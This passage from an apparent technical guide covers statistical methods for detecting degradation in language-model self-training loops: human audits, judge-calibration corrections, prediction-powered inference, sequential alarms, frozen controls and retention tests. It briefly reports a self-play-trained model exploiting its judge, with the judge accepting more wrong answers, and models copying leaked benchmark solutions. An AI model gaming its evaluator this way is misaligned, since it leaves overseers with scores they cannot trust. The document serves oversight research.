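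Unanimous answers should have their own stratum because majority voting locks in errors there. A band such as "vote share above 0.8" would mix these answers with ones that the loop is still revising. A separate stratum also lets the developer decide how many unanimous answers people check. Suppose 10% of answers are unanimous early in a run, with 90% of them right, and 60% of the other answers are right. A proportional audit of 200 answers includes only 20 unanimous ones. Raising that to 60 of the 200 triples the number of labels on the answers that matter most here, and increases the typical error in estimated overall accuracy only from 3.4 to 3.7 points.

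Once nearly all answers are unanimous, a developer needs another way to divide them. Any grouping works as long as it doesn't depend on the new labels. Disagreement with an independent model is a good choice, because the loop doesn't train on it. Suppose that model agrees with 650 of the 950 high-confidence answers and disagrees with 300, and that 540 of the 650 and 80 of the 300 are right. Stratifying by both agreement and confidence would then reduce the number of labels needed by about 30%, compared with 1% for confidence alone.

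*Active testing* extends this idea by using a second model to predict which answers are most informative to check. The developer picks answers one at a time, with probabilities based on those predictions. To keep the estimate unbiased, an answer picked at a tenth of the average rate has to count ten times as much. In a self-training loop, this can make the estimate very unreliable if the second model also gives high confidence to a locked-in error. People will then rarely check answers with that error, and each one they find will change the estimate a lot. A minimum sampling rate for unanimous answers reduces this problem.

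### Correcting a judge's grades

A language model can grade thousands of answers for the price of a few expert labels, but its acceptance rate isn't the accuracy. Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy. The judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers, called its *sensitivity*, and a share $a$ of wrong ones, its *false-positive rate*. It therefore accepts a share

$$q=s\,\theta+a\,(1-\theta)$$

of all answers. Solving for $\theta$ gives

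$$\theta=\frac{q-a}{s-a}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it for disease screening in 1978. It is the previous section's correction for human graders, written in terms of accepted answers.

Suppose people check 200 random answers and find 120 right and 80 wrong. The judge accepts 108 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones, so $s=0.9$ and $a=0.3$. It then grades 10,000 more answers and accepts 66%. The corrected accuracy is $(0.66-0.3)/(0.9-0.3)$, or 60%.

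But the 200 labels already gave an accuracy of 60% without the judge. Which estimate is more precise? If $M$ is the number of answers the judge grades, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers used to calibrate it, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-a)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{M}+\frac{\theta^2s(1-s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2a(1-a)}{n_0}\right].$$

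In the example, the standard error is 4.4 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 labels alone. Grading more answers shrinks only the first term, which is already tiny. The other two come from uncertainty about the judge.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models grade each other's answers to test how often using a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Only 6 of 56 target–judge pairs needed fewer labels than a simple random audit on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. The comparison favoured the judges, since it assumed unlimited free judgements and the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for calibration.

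An accurate judge may still not reduce the number of labels needed. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, 84% of its verdicts were correct, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 is right about 80% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would be about 80% accurate and have $s-a=0$. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, which needed about 31% fewer labels. After adding the cost of the judge, that pair saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09. The least favourable of the six pairs saved money only if a label cost more than $21.55.

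The correction suits tasks where a good judge has to process a very large fixed collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. This assumes that both rates are the same across the whole collection, which they list as a limitation.

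### A judge calibrated in round 1 and used in round 6

Self-training can break that assumption by changing the kinds of wrong answers the model gives. For example, a developer might reuse the calibration from round 1 to save labels, but by round 6 the model may give more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Right answers the judge accepts, $s$ | 90% | 90% |
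| Wrong answers the judge accepts, $a$ | 30% | 50% |
| Answers accepted, $q$ | 66% | 70% |
| Estimate with the round 1 calibration | 60% | 67% |

The estimate rises by 7 points while accuracy falls by 10.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) observed this kind of drift in a model trained through self-play against a judge. The judge accepted more wrong answers while the model's true accuracy stayed about the same. This drift doesn't always happen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward from a carefully calibrated judge never exceeded the true accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, the model in training, but finding that out required an answer key.

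A judge's error rates can also differ greatly between two models that nobody trained against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration made it appear 33 points worse with one judge and 22 points worse with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. With the first judge, $s-a$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

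Fiedler recommends checking $s-a$ separately for each model before sharing a calibration. In a self-training loop, that requires collecting new labels for the current checkpoint, which sharing was supposed to avoid. The check can also miss problems. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in $s-a$ was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

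*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) has a language model recheck answers that the checker rejected, and uses the results to update its estimate of how often the checker rejects right answers during training. Detecting the drift in the table would require people to check a random sample of accepted answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

A safer way to use a judge is to start from the human labels and let the judge reduce their sampling error. *Prediction-powered inference* does this with

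$$\hat\theta=\bar z_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,\big(\bar w_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar w_{\text{labelled}}\big),$$

where $\bar z$ is the share of answers that people found right and $\bar w$ is the share the judge accepted. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts. The original method uses $\lambda=1$.

Suppose people mark 62% of 200 answers as right. The judge accepts 70% of them, but only 66% of 10,000 others. This suggests that the 200 happened to be slightly easier than usual, so the method lowers the estimate from 62% to 58% with $\lambda=1$, or to 59% with $\lambda=0.64$, the best weight for the round 1 judge.

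Any bias in the judge appears in both $\bar w$ terms and cancels. This requires both sets of answers to be random samples from the same checkpoint, so each round needs fresh labels. If the judge gets worse, the method remains unbiased but saves fewer labels. The table shows the standard error in percentage points with 200 new labels and 10,000 judged answers, using the rates from the round 1 and round 6 example.

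| Method | Round 1 | Round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrected judge, recalibrated each round | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=1$ | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ | 2.7 | 3.2 |

With the best weight, the share of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. That comes to 38% in round 1 and 19% in round 6.

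*PPI++* (2023) estimates the best weight from the data and claims that the resulting intervals always improve on those from labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this isn't true for small samples, because a few labels don't give a reliable estimate of how good the judge is. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200.

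The intervals can also be too narrow if the same labels are used to set the weight and measure the uncertainty. In an experiment with protein data, intervals based on 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in half, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. This raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 labels, so it may be better not to use a judge in an audit that small.

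### Testing after every round

If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, one per round, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Tests that share prompts have correlated results, which lowers this figure but usually leaves it well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, as Rabanser and colleagues did for drift tests. Here that gives a level of 0.25% for each test. Detecting a 5-point drop at a flip rate of 15% then takes about 800 shared prompts instead of 370. The developer also has to fix the number of tests in advance.

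*E-values* remain valid however often the results are checked. An e-value is the current stake in a betting test like that of Liu and colleagues. The stake starts at 1, and raising an alarm when it reaches 20 limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%.

To compare a checkpoint with the starting model, one can bet on each prompt where only one of them is right. Multiply the stake by 4/3 for a loss and by 2/3 for a gain. If losses and gains are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. In the previous section's audit, with 40 losses and 20 gains, the stake would end at

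$$\left(\tfrac43\right)^{40}\left(\tfrac23\right)^{20}\approx30,$$

which is enough for an alarm. At that ratio of losses to gains, the stake reaches 20 after about 53 flips, or roughly 350 prompts at a flip rate of 15%. The developer can look after every answer and carry the stake over from round to round, provided each round uses fresh random prompts.

A *confidence sequence* applies the same principle to intervals. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one planned sample size. The sequence's intervals are wider as a result.

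Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use confidence sequences to build an alarm in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. For a total false-alarm chance of 5%, their procedure works as follows.

1. Measure the original error rate on labelled data and compute an upper bound that holds with 97.5% probability.
2. Choose how large an increase to tolerate.
3. As new labels arrive, update a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. Use a confidence sequence, so that the bound holds at all times with 97.5% probability.
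4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance.

Suppose the starting model is wrong on 20% of the labelled answers, the upper bound on its error rate is 22.5%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm goes off once the lower bound on the new error rate passes 27.5%, the sum of the upper bound and the tolerance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the procedure on a classifier of handwritten digits, with the alarm set to detect a 10-point rise in errors. Unaltered images caused no alarm. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though to a person it is arguably the mildest change.

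Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this procedure with prediction-powered inference. In one experiment, they monitored a small language model answering questions, using one true label and 15 labels from another model at each step. From step 200, they added questions that the small model couldn't answer. The small model's average error since the start passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm around step 500, compared with step 530 for true labels alone. Stronger labelling models led to earlier alarms, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1. These delays are long even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than the usual 5%.

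Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history, since 200 good steps dilute the bad ones that follow. A self-training loop that improves before it declines would have the same problem. The stake in the betting example also shrinks during good rounds. After 40 gains and 20 losses, it is about 0.00003. If losses then outnumbered gains two to one, an alarm would take about 240 flips instead of 53.

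Podkopaev and Ramdas's solution is to start an additional test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. In a self-training loop, the developer could start one each round, so that the newest tests don't include the good rounds before the degradation. The chance of ever having a false alarm is then no longer limited to 5%, but the method guarantees an average wait of at least $1/\delta$ rounds before the first false alarm, where $\delta$ is the level of each test. At the 5% level that is only 20 rounds, so a 20-round loop needs a stricter level, such as 1%, which raises the minimum average to 100 rounds.

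## Held-out benchmarks and comparison with a frozen model

A *held-out set* is a fixed collection of labelled problems that the loop never trains on, such as a public benchmark with an answer key. Once the set exists, testing another checkpoint takes only computing time, whereas fresh audits need new labels every round. The developer can also track a single problem across rounds to see when the model stopped solving it, which is impossible when each audit uses new prompts.

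A held-out set can't replace audits, because its problems can leak into training and its reference answers can be wrong. It also covers only some of the model's skills, and a developer who keeps using it to decide when to stop training will overfit to it.

### Two coding benchmarks that lost their value

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so correct fixes that used another name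 failed. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and some tasks outside the audit may also be faulty.

The tasks had also leaked. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes from memory. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce details the task leaves unstated, so it can pass tests that a correct solution written from scratch would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of test results, now labels the benchmark as flawed.

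OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

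A faulty task that every checkpoint fails has no effect on a comparison between checkpoints. Leaked answers are a bigger problem for monitoring, because a model could keep reproducing them while it loses the ability to solve new problems. In a self-training loop, training on a benchmark's questions can make its scores misleading even if the answers are withheld. Several experiments described earlier trained and tested models on the same AIME 2024 questions, so their results don't measure performance on new questions.

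### Stopping on a validation set

Developers often keep the checkpoint that scores best on a held-out set, which they then call a validation set. This method came very close to finding the best checkpoints in the six loops that Wang, Li and colleagues studied.

However, the highest score is usually an overestimate, as it is when a developer reuses one audit sample to pick the best of several checkpoints. The chart would show a peak and a decline even if the model's accuracy never changed.

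*Third Eye* (2026), a study of repeated self-improvement, avoids this by choosing checkpoints on one set of problems and scoring them on another. It also compares each update with the unchanged parent model, because the best of several updates can still be worse than no update. In one comparison of 32 runs, a policy for accepting updates ended 0.27 points below keeping the parent (interval −0.80 to 0.21), so there was no evidence that the policy helped. The study also notes that a checkpoint's current score doesn't reflect how the next update will affect it.

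### A ledger of gains and losses

Even without further training, a model will seem to gain or lose the ability to solve a few problems between two tests. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how many problems change this way using a *frozen control*, a copy of the starting model that gets no further training but goes through the same evaluation as the trained model.

They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 problems each, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They compared three ways of choosing the training solutions:

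- **Majority voting** kept the model's own solutions that agreed with the most common of eight answers.
- **STaR** kept the model's own solutions that matched the true answer, so it needed an answer key.
- **Distillation** used correct solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It served as a comparison that should teach the model something new.

At every checkpoint, they sampled 128 answers to each test problem and calculated the *solve rate*, the share that were right. A problem counts as solved if this rate is at least 0.59 and as unsolved if it is below 0.41. In between, it keeps its previous status. These limits lie two standard errors either side of one half, since

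$$\tfrac12\pm2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4\cdot128}}\approx0.5\pm0.09.$$

At the start there is no previous status, so the limit is 0.5. A problem is *learned* if it is unsolved at the start and solved at the end, and *corrupted* if the reverse is true. The *corruption-to-learning ratio* is the number of corrupted problems divided by the number of learned ones. A ratio above 1 means the model has lost more problems than it gained.

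The table shows the results on 1,163 mathematics problems of medium difficulty. The control's counts are medians over many orderings of its test runs.

| Model | Learned | Corrupted | Ratio | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 145 | 88 | 0.61 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| STaR | 149 | 106 | 0.71 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| Frozen control | 10 | 8 | – | About 55% throughout |

Both forms of self-training corrupted more than ten times as many problems as the control, while average accuracy rose. Majority voting corrupted 88 problems, and the solve rates of 60 of them fell by more than 0.234. No problem's solve rate moved by more than that in 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself.

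The losses from majority voting also grew every round:

| Majority voting | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean accuracy | 55.0% | 58.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| Learned since the start | 0 | 57 | 119 | 145 |
| Corrupted since the start | 0 | 33 | 59 | 88 |

With STaR, accuracy barely changed between rounds one and two (59.0% to 59.1%), while the number of corrupted problems rose from 48 to 98. A developer who tracked only average accuracy would have missed this increase.

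The researchers chose problems that could easily go either way, so these counts don't measure forgetting in ordinary use. On 200 problems from the more typical MATH-500 benchmark, majority voting corrupted two and the control corrupted one.

### Seven measurement failures

Xu and colleagues found seven mistakes in their own measurements that would have led to wrong conclusions.

| Mistake | What it produced | Remedy |
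| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer per problem | An untrained model seemed to lose 9 problems and gain 6 | Sample many answers |
| Counting one lucky success as a new ability | An untrained model seemed to gain 7 of 25 problems it had never solved | Test each problem against pooled baseline runs |
| Ignoring the length limit | Longer answers counted as lost ability | Log truncated answers |
| Too few problems | A pilot gave 24 changes when comparing two methods needed about 249 for each | Calculate the sample size first |
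| One training seed | Majority voting looked less harmful than STaR | Train with at least three seeds |
| Too few safety prompts | Ten prompts showed a 10-point fall in refusals, which 50 prompts did not confirm | Use more prompts |
| Measuring the control once | A false-gain rate of about 6% looked like zero | Keep several baseline runs |

When monitoring for degradation, the most important mistakes to avoid are grading a single answer and ignoring the length limit, because both make the model appear to have gotten worse when it hasn't.

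*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable next token, so an unchanged model should repeat its answers exactly.

1. They gave the untrained model 200 MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding and graded one answer to each.
2. They repeated the test with the same model, prompts and settings.
3. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, a corruption-to-learning ratio of 1.5.
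4. They then compared solve rates from 128 samples per problem. This time they found one loss and no gains.

The main cause was that the server processes many requests together. The grouping can change the rounding in its calculations, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. On one geometry problem, the two responses were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged and gave final answers of 180 and 120. Sending requests one at a time reduced the changed verdicts from 16 to 4 out of 200.

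On the 1,163 medium problems, greedy decoding showed 120 corrupted problems in the untrained model, more than the 88 and 106 that repeated sampling showed in the trained models. A developer who graded single answers therefore could not have told real losses from false ones.

**Truncated answers.** The distilled model shows how a length limit can make an improving model look worse.

1. Answers on the medium problems could have at most 2,048 tokens. An answer that reached the limit had no final result and counted as wrong.
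2. The distilled model adopted its teacher's wordy style. After one round, 65.3% of its answers reached the limit, up from 16.5%.
3. After three rounds, it had 177 corrupted problems and 161 learned ones, which made distillation look like the most destructive method.
4. Among answers that finished, accuracy had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%.

The 84.5% is probably too high as an estimate of accuracy without a length limit, because easier problems tend to have shorter answers. The study's figures imply that about 35% of the final answers reached the limit, so the accuracy without it could have been from 55% to 90%. Rerunning the truncated answers with a higher limit would narrow this range.

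Truncation can also indicate real damage. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used majority votes as a reward for reinforcement learning and tested the model on AIME problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. All three seeds collapsed into endless repetition, one after the first round, one after the second and one after the third.

In the seed that took two rounds, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 29.5% in round one, but truncation jumped from 4.5% to 47%. The votes in round two were more unanimous than those in round one and more often correct (85.1% versus 77.9%), yet after the update based on them, truncation reached 96% and accuracy fell to 9.0%. Truncation also rose a round before accuracy fell in the seed that took three rounds, while in the remaining seed both changed in the same round. Counting truncated answers needs no labels, so it is worth doing in every round.

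### Several baselines and several seeds

Repeating the control matters because a single comparison can look perfect by luck. Researchers often count a problem as newly learned if the starting model never solved it in its samples and the trained model solved it at least once. By this measure, the untrained model "gained" 7 of 25 problems, each with a single success in 128 samples. Requiring two successes reduced the false gains to zero in that comparison, but the false-gain rate was still 5.8% over 110 comparisons between 11 baseline runs.

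With four baseline runs, the estimate could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. It took nine runs to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the estimate from all 11. Developers may already have several baseline runs, because every training run that starts with an evaluation of the same model provides one.

Xu and colleagues then pooled the 11 runs and tested each problem separately. Of the 22 problems that the starting model rarely or never solved, distillation improved 8 to 11 per seed, and self-training improved 0 to 2. This fits the sharpening theory, which is that self-training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

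The outcome of majority voting also depended on the training seed. On the same 175 medium problems, the three seeds gave the following results.

| Majority voting | Learned | Corrupted | Ratio | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 0 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | +4.0 points |
| Seed 1 | 19 | 29 | 1.53 | −2.8 points |
| Seed 2 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 | −1.0 point |

STaR gained more than it lost with every seed. Majority voting lost more than it gained in two runs, but neither difference is significant by the paired test used for human audits, so these runs are weak evidence that majority voting does net harm. They do show that after one successful run, the next can still fail with the same data and settings.

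### Choosing problems that can reveal a loss

A very hard benchmark can make a harmful loop look safe, because a model can regress only on problems it already solves. When Xu and colleagues trained directly on the 60 AIME problems, the majority answer was right only 26% to 30% of the time. They had predicted more corruption where the votes were less reliable, but found none, because the starting model reliably solved only eight of the problems.

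The medium set was drawn from 10,999 problems by sampling eight answers to each and choosing from those with a solve rate between 25% and 75%. The starting model was then measured again with new samples, because some problems had got into the set by luck. Their solve rates would tend to shift on resampling even if the model stayed the same, and comparing later checkpoints with the original scores would make that shift look like a change in the model.

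As in a human audit, the set should also include problems the starting model always solves, because people are likely to rely on those answers.

Sampling 128 answers to each of 1,163 problems at four checkpoints produces about 600,000 answers, which cost nearly $500 per method in this study. Far fewer answers may be enough. When the researchers kept only 16 per problem, they still found 69 corrupted problems after majority voting, compared with seven in a frozen control.

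### Skills outside the training target

A held-out set of mathematics problems can't show whether a model has become worse at something else. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked models during fine-tuning on example answers. Accuracy on problems unlike the training data peaked and then fell, while accuracy on held-out problems similar to that data kept rising.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), training a vision-language model on reasoning tasks caused substantial forgetting, especially on tasks that need little reasoning. In *RL's Razor* (2025), scores on earlier benchmarks were nearly unchanged after reinforcement learning, but the model was rewarded for true success, a signal that a self-training loop lacks.

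The effect of training on other tasks also depends on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen and a Gemma model trained on the same mathematics data both improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that several kinds of self-improving system, including ones that train on their own outputs, lost skills they had already mastered.

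Developers need *retention tests* for skills that the loop doesn't train. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. It also used two safety datasets, because fine-tuning often weakens safety training.

Averaging these tests can hide a loss. *TMS* (2026) proposes a forgetting score that counts only declines. If $\Delta_b$ is the change on benchmark $b$ and there are $B$ benchmarks, the score is

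$$\mathcal F=\frac1B\sum_{b}\min(\Delta_b,0).$$

For changes of +6, +2, 0, −3 and −5 points, the average change is zero and the forgetting score is −1.6. But noise also produces declines. If each change has a standard error of 2 points, an untrained model will score about −0.8 on average, so the forgetting score needs a frozen control too.

The same problem occurs within a single benchmark, where learning one fact can offset forgetting another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted losses and gains question by question in almost 30 combinations of models and training methods. Training base models on worked reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and logic. It generally caused little forgetting, except on questions about culture, where losses were large.

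They subtract an estimate of the losses that come from lucky guesses. With $k$ options, accuracy $a$ before training and $a'$ after it, the estimate is

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a').$$

This estimate can be too low. Suppose an unchanged model scores 80% on questions with four options and makes a new random guess each time it doesn't know the answer. It must have guessed right on 6.7% of the questions. On a second attempt, it will get three-quarters of those wrong, so 5% of all questions will look forgotten. The formula gives only 1.3%, because it applies the overall error rate of 20% to questions that the model gets wrong 75% of the time. A frozen control would measure the 5% directly.

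Retention tests also need enough questions to detect small changes. Xu and colleagues asked their models 50 mildly harmful questions to see whether self-training made them refuse less often. They ran the test three times on the same majority-vote checkpoints, and refusals fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. Only the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant. The researchers concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, which could still matter in practice. Detecting a smaller change would take more questions, since sampling more answers to each question adds much less information.

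## Combining the signals into a rule for stopping or rolling back

Each signal detects some types of failure and misses others. In the table, lead time is the time from a signal's warning to a visible loss of accuracy.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Measured lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy, varied wording | Narrowing text | Fixed answers after random text | Almost none | Inconsistent |
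| Truncated or unreadable answers | Endless repetition | Fluent errors | Almost none | One round in two of three runs |
| Vote share, confidence | Loss of disagreement | Whether the majority is right | Almost none | None shown |
| Mutual information of prompts and answers | Fixed answer for all prompts | A different wrong answer to each prompt | Several samples per prompt | Not measured on final answers |
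| Learnable information gain | Rounds that add nothing new | New mistakes | About 2% more computation | One to four rounds before the accuracy peak |
| Metamorphic tests | Fixed answers, some memorised errors | Consistent misconceptions | A few hundred checked pairs | Not measured in a loop |
| Independent models | Errors the other model doesn't share | Shared errors | One set of stored answers | Not measured in a loop |
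| Hidden states | Prompts becoming indistinguishable | Whether answers are right | Access to the weights | Two generations |
| Drift tests | Any large change | Whether the change is good | Healthy runs for comparison | Not measured in a loop |
| Human audit | Any sufficiently large loss, including to an exploited judge | Small losses, errors that graders accept | Often hundreds of labels | None, since it measures the loss itself |
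| Held-out benchmark | Losses in tested skills, including rare ones if sampled repeatedly | Untested skills, leaked answers | Computing time | None, since it measures the loss itself |

These lead times aren't comparable. Wang, Li and colleagues counted rounds until accuracy peaked, Xu and colleagues counted rounds until it fell, and *Silent Collapse* counted generations until perplexity had risen fivefold.

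*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, claims a lead time of 30 to 100 steps for token entropy, shrinking reward variation, and jumps in KL divergence or gradient size. This is based on a practitioner's experience, not a controlled comparison, and entropy also falls in healthy runs. But the guide's advice to set every threshold before the run is sound, because a threshold chosen afterwards can be made to fit any curve.

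### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 5% of rounds make the model worse. A monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those rounds and in 10% of healthy ones. Over 1,000 rounds, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degrading rounds | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy rounds | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real. A developer who rolled back at every alarm would undo 95 healthy rounds to catch 40 bad ones. If false alarms were independent, a healthy ten-round loop would have a 65% chance of at least one rollback.

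It is better to respond to an alarm with an audit. If the audit detects 80% of real declines and wrongly reports a decline in 5% of rounds without one, it confirms 32 of the 40 real alarms and about 5 of the 95 false ones. About 87% of the confirmed alarms are then real, and people audit 135 rounds instead of 1,000.

However, this procedure catches only 32 of the 50 degrading rounds, and ten of the 50 never get an audit because there was no alarm. Some audits therefore have to follow a fixed schedule. Scheduled audits matter most for failures that a monitor can't detect at all, because it would miss those in every round rather than in 20% of rounds.

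The true share of degrading rounds depends on the loop. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that every label-free method it tested eventually collapsed, so the risk grows with the length of training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found more collapse with larger training sets and higher-entropy starting models. If 20% of rounds degrade, 67% of alarms are real.

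Detection rates are also uncertain. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested an alarm on agents that carry out household tasks in a text game. The alarm combined token entropy, answer length and how well the agent predicted what it would see next, with thresholds fixed in advance. It came 13 to 73 steps before each of three collapses, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With so few runs, the Wilson intervals include a detection rate as low as 44% and a false-alarm rate as high as 38%.

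### Several alarms from the same outputs

If a second monitor had the same error rates and its alarms were independent of the first monitor's, both would go off in 32 degrading rounds and about 10 healthy ones, so 77% of double alarms would be correct.

Vote share, answer entropy and reward variance don't corroborate one another, because all three are computed from the same vote counts. On a problem with two candidate answers, any one of them determines the other two. Alarms set at equivalent thresholds therefore fire together, and the chance that the degradation is real stays at 30%, the same as with one alarm.

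Most pairs of signals fall in between. Suppose that when the first alarm fires, the second also fires in 95% of degrading rounds and 60% of healthy ones. That leaves 38 real double alarms and 57 false ones, so 40% are real. Developers can estimate this overlap by running the loop on a task with known answers.

An independent model's answers add information that the vote counts lack. Metamorphic tests also help, because the model has to answer new questions. But all of these tests can miss a misconception that both models share, so an audit is still necessary even when all the signals agree.

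### A collapse within 20 steps

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming problems. An automatic grader ran each program and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct. Because this reward came from outside the model, the timing in this study shows only by analogy how quickly a developer has to react in a label-free loop.

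In a single run with the larger model, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The main experiments ran ten 20-step campaigns in sequence, each starting from a checkpoint of the previous one. With the larger model and no intervention, the pass rate within a campaign peaked at 34% on average and ended at 17%.

Lin defines collapse as a fall below 30% of the campaign's peak and places it at about step 17 of 20. On average, 78% of the drop from peak to end happened in a single step, so a check that compared the end of the campaign with its peak came too late.

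The exact timing is doubtful because a collapse at step 17 should leave three steps, but Lin reports that none were left. Another count by Lin shows only about a quarter of the campaigns ending below 30% of their peak. The peak is also the highest of many noisy measurements, which exaggerates the drop that follows.

Lin tested an early-stopping rule that started each campaign from the previous campaign's best checkpoint. The rule limited each campaign to three more steps than the previous one took to peak, but kept the limit between 8 and 20 steps. The table shows the larger model's final pass rates under two training methods. REINFORCE uses the rewards directly, while GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same problem.

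| | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention (five seeds) | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Early stopping (three seeds) | 22.2% | 17.0% |

With GRPO, early stopping improved the results of two seeds by about 3 and 4 points. The third seed did well for nine campaigns, then fell from 35% to zero in the tenth. Lin also lists the untrained model at 25%, above all four averages, although the test conditions may differ. A rollback rule should therefore allow a return to the starting model.

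Rolling back had mixed results too. Lin restarted training for 20 steps from three checkpoints of the long run. The restarts from steps 50, 100 and 150 ended at pass rates of 81%, 77% and zero, but averaged 27%, 31% and 24% over the 20 steps, so the final values may be largely noise. Always continuing from the best checkpoint gave 0.4% in a three-campaign test, compared with 24.2% for ordinary training, yet it gave 25.9% in a single ten-campaign run.

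### How often to check

Let $I$ be the number of steps between checks and $A$ the number of steps that training continues during an audit. Let $\ell$ be the signal's lead time, and $c$ the number of steps from the first loss of accuracy to the largest loss the developer will tolerate. In the worst case, the signal crosses its threshold just after a check, so the developer needs

$$I+A\le \ell+c.$$

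In Lin's long run, the pass rate fell by about 81 points in 150 steps, or roughly half a point per step. A tolerance of 5 points gives $c\approx9$. If we use the shortest lead time from Wang's experiment, 13 steps, then $I+A$ can be at most 22 steps.

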